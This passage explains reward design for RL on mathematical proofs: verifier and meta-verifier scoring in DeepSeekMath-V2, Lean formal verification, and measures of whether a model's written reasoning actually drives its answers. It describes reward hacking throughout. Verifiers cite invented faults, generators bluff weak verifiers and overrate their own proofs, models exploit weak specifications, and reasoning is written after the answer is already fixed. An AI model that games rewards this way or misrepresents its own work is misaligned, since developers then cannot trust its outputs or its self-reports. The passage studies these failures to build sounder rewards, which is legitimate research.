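This is an outcome reward, so it has the same weakness as a reward for the final number. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier can earn full reward by giving it 0 and citing a nonexistent mistake. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with an invented criticism could earn nothing.

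The average grade for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for testing, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these grades, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier grades highly, even if they are no better.

### Rewarding the proof and an honest assessment of it

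The generator, the model that writes the proofs, could now earn the verifier's score as its reward. But when Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and then assess it, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore rewarded the assessment too:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's grade for the generator's account of its own faults. The first term rewards better proofs. In the second, 1 − |s′ − s| rewards an accurate score, and m rewards naming faults that are really there. If m = 1, the possible rewards include:

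| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a proof has a chance p of being completely right and is otherwise worthless. Claiming success earns p on average, and admitting failure earns 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.5, so the generator earns more by admitting failure whenever failure is more likely than success. Failing on purpose does not increase the reward, because a deliberately bad proof with an honest assessment earns 0.24, while a real attempt with the same assessment earns 0.24 + 0.52p on average.

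The second term also gives GRPO a training signal when every proof in a group is worthless. If the model claims success in seven of eight attempts and fully admits the faults in the other, GRPO reinforces the attempt that admits them. This teaches the model to be honest about its faults, but not how to solve the problem.

The generator can earn more by finding a fault before it finishes than by admitting the fault, because it can then try to repair the proof and earn a reward of up to 1. The prompt includes the grading rules and an instruction to keep fixing problems until the model can make no further progress.

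### How a generator could exploit a weak verifier

Whether these rewards discourage bluffing depends on the verifier's accuracy. Suppose that a careful attempt at a hard problem succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise admits where it is stuck, while the verifier accepts a bluff, a polished argument with a hidden gap, 30% of the time. If only the proof's score counts, careful attempts earn 0.10 on average and bluffs earn 0.30, so RL teaches bluffing. If the self-assessment reward adds 0.24 for each admitted failure, careful attempts earn 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.24 = 0.316, slightly more than bluffs. With a slightly worse verifier, bluffs would again earn more.

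The extra term can even penalize an honest self-assessment. If the verifier misses a gap and scores the proof 1, a generator that scores its own proof 0 because of that gap receives a reward of 0.76 instead of 1.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) constructs a simple task with an incomplete checker. The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the checker tests only the last pair. The model therefore earns the same reward for getting only that pair right as for getting all six right.

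As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. To label these proofs without mathematicians, they had the verifier assess each one many times and the meta-verifier check every criticism. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the assessments that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no criticisms, the proof got a score of 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

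Repeated readings help a lot with faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each reading independently has a 10% chance of catching a fault, 64 readings have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once. But 64 readings are no better than one if the verifier never detects that kind of fault. The generator also starts from a copy of the verifier's parameters, so the two may well miss the same kinds of fault.

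One check is to use a different judge for testing, as Qu and colleagues did. During RL, GPT-OSS-20B scored their model's proofs from 0 to 7, using a separate marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 3 Pro graded the test proofs. RL raised the score on one set of proofs from 33.3% to 44.9%, but on another only from 39.5% to 40.0%. An expert who read a sample found no clear sign of attempts to exploit the grader. The expert agreed with Gemini's scores on most problems, but some were a little high. The expert judged one proof incorrect, and Gemini had given it a much higher score than the expert did.

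RL training on proofs also raised the model's score on problems with checkable answers from 57.5% to 67.5%, even though the training included no answer-only problems.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 in competition

Mathematicians graded DeepSeekMath-V2's best proofs for three contests. It solved five of the six problems on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. The best human score that year was 90.

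These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight assessments and wrote a revision for every pair, up to 512 per round. This continued for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 assessments. The results therefore depend on the model's skill at finding faults as well as at writing proofs.

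On problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, the model made 32 separate series of attempts, and the proofs it scored highest in its self-assessments were much better than average, according to the verifier. But Shao and colleagues don't report competition results for a model trained without the self-assessment reward or the meta-verifier, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Formal proofs as a source of reward

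A formal proof is checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). It therefore doesn't need a judge, whom a polished argument might persuade. In Lean, a widely used system for this, both the theorem and its proof are written as code. A model can earn a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't.

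Lean can also score single steps, much like the program that checked Zhang and colleagues' generated arithmetic problems. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the whole proof with one for each tactic, a command that carries out one step of the argument. The step rewards don't require a second language model or a reference solution that lists the expected steps.

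Lean doesn't check whether the code states the intended theorem. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the blog Xena, gives an example of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for n of at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and a model trained to prove it could never earn a reward. A statement that is accidentally too easy is worse, because the model earns full reward without proving anything useful.

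Models can also earn reward without solving the intended problem when they write a program along with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used RL to raise the average reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but found that models exploited weak specifications. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

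Writing a correct statement can take a lot of work. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needed more than 10,000 lines of new code. The blog also reports that OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

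AI proof writing had reached the most famous open problems by late 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof discussed in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) came without a human-readable paper. Torres points out that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof. Most questions that people ask a model have no formal proof, so the only thing to check besides the answer is the reasoning the model writes before it.

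### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how RL changes that reasoning. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), tests whether the model uses it. They cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to its original answer. If the full reasoning has T tokens, then

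CIR = average over k = 1, …, T of JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. If the model gives its answer a probability of 95% from the first token onwards, CIR is 0, because the reasoning made no difference. If the probability is 25% for the first four-fifths of the reasoning and 95% after that, CIR is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms).

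Their second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to follow. They delete every mention of the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer from what remains, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. In a puzzle about transforming a grid of numbers, reasoning that consists only of "mirror the grid, then crop it" would usually score 0, because nobody can produce the final grid from that alone.

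Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. A clear argument with a mistake in it can lead GPT-4o-mini to the same wrong answer twice, which gives an SR of 1.

Yu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 types of puzzles and math problems, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning the model's answer was practically fixed before it began to reason. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

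To test whether the reasoning was useful, they also trained models to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were on average about 5 points less accurate than those that didn't. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. So the first group of tasks had no reward gap favouring the kind of reasoning the model had learned to write.

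### Examples first, or a reward for the reasoning

Better reasoning could still have helped on those tasks. Yu and colleagues chose eight on which both measures had ended near zero, such as small sudokus and counting the 1s in a binary number. They had o3-mini write explanations as if teaching a student, and used SFT to train the model on this reasoning without the final answers. Then they ran the same RL as before. These are the approximate results at the end:

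| SFT examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without SFT, but reached roughly 50–63% after SFT on the larger sets of examples. The model could therefore gain a lot from reasoning on these tasks, but it hardly ever wrote useful reasoning before it saw the examples. Llama had the same difficulty with checking and backtracking in Countdown, which SFT also solved.

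Yu and colleagues also tried adding SR or CIR to the reward, without any SFT:

reward = score for the answer + SR

or

reward = score for the answer + CIR

In both cases, the reasoning improved on the rewarded measure and generally on the other one too, while accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RL. On tasks where the base model had almost no success, the extra reward didn't reliably help it find right answers. The SR reward gives 2 for a right answer with clear reasoning, and 1 for either a wrong answer with clear reasoning or a right answer with unclear reasoning, so it rewards clarity even when the argument is wrong.

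A model could also raise SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, since GPT-4o-mini would then have the question both times. Yu and colleagues checked for this by deleting paraphrases of the question and measuring SR again, and the improvement remained. CIR may also have a loophole. A model that fills most of its reasoning with empty text and solves the problem only at the end would score well, because cutting the text early would change its answer. Yu and colleagues don't report a test for this.

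### What to make of a model's reasoning

People read a model's reasoning for two purposes, and a low CIR matters much less for the first, which is to check whether an answer is right. A valid proof is valid even if the model settled on the conclusion before writing it. The danger here is a confident argument with a gap in it, which is what Petrov and colleagues found. Reading for general plausibility won't catch the gap, so the reader has to check each step or use a checker that does.

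A model's reasoning can show why it gave an answer, for example whether it relied on a shortcut or had a hidden aim, only if the answer depends on that reasoning. High accuracy is not evidence that it does. A developer can test this directly by cutting the reasoning short and seeing whether the answer changes. The test should use the same kind of task the developer is interested in, because the results of Yu and colleagues varied so much between tasks. If the answer stays the same, a harmless-looking explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

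The main results come from a model with 3 billion parameters, tested mostly on short puzzles, some of which it could learn to solve without writing out any reasoning. Written reasoning is likely to be more informative on problems that a model can't solve without it. In the geometry tasks, for example, the trained model wrote out slopes, equations and intersection points, and its answers depended on them.
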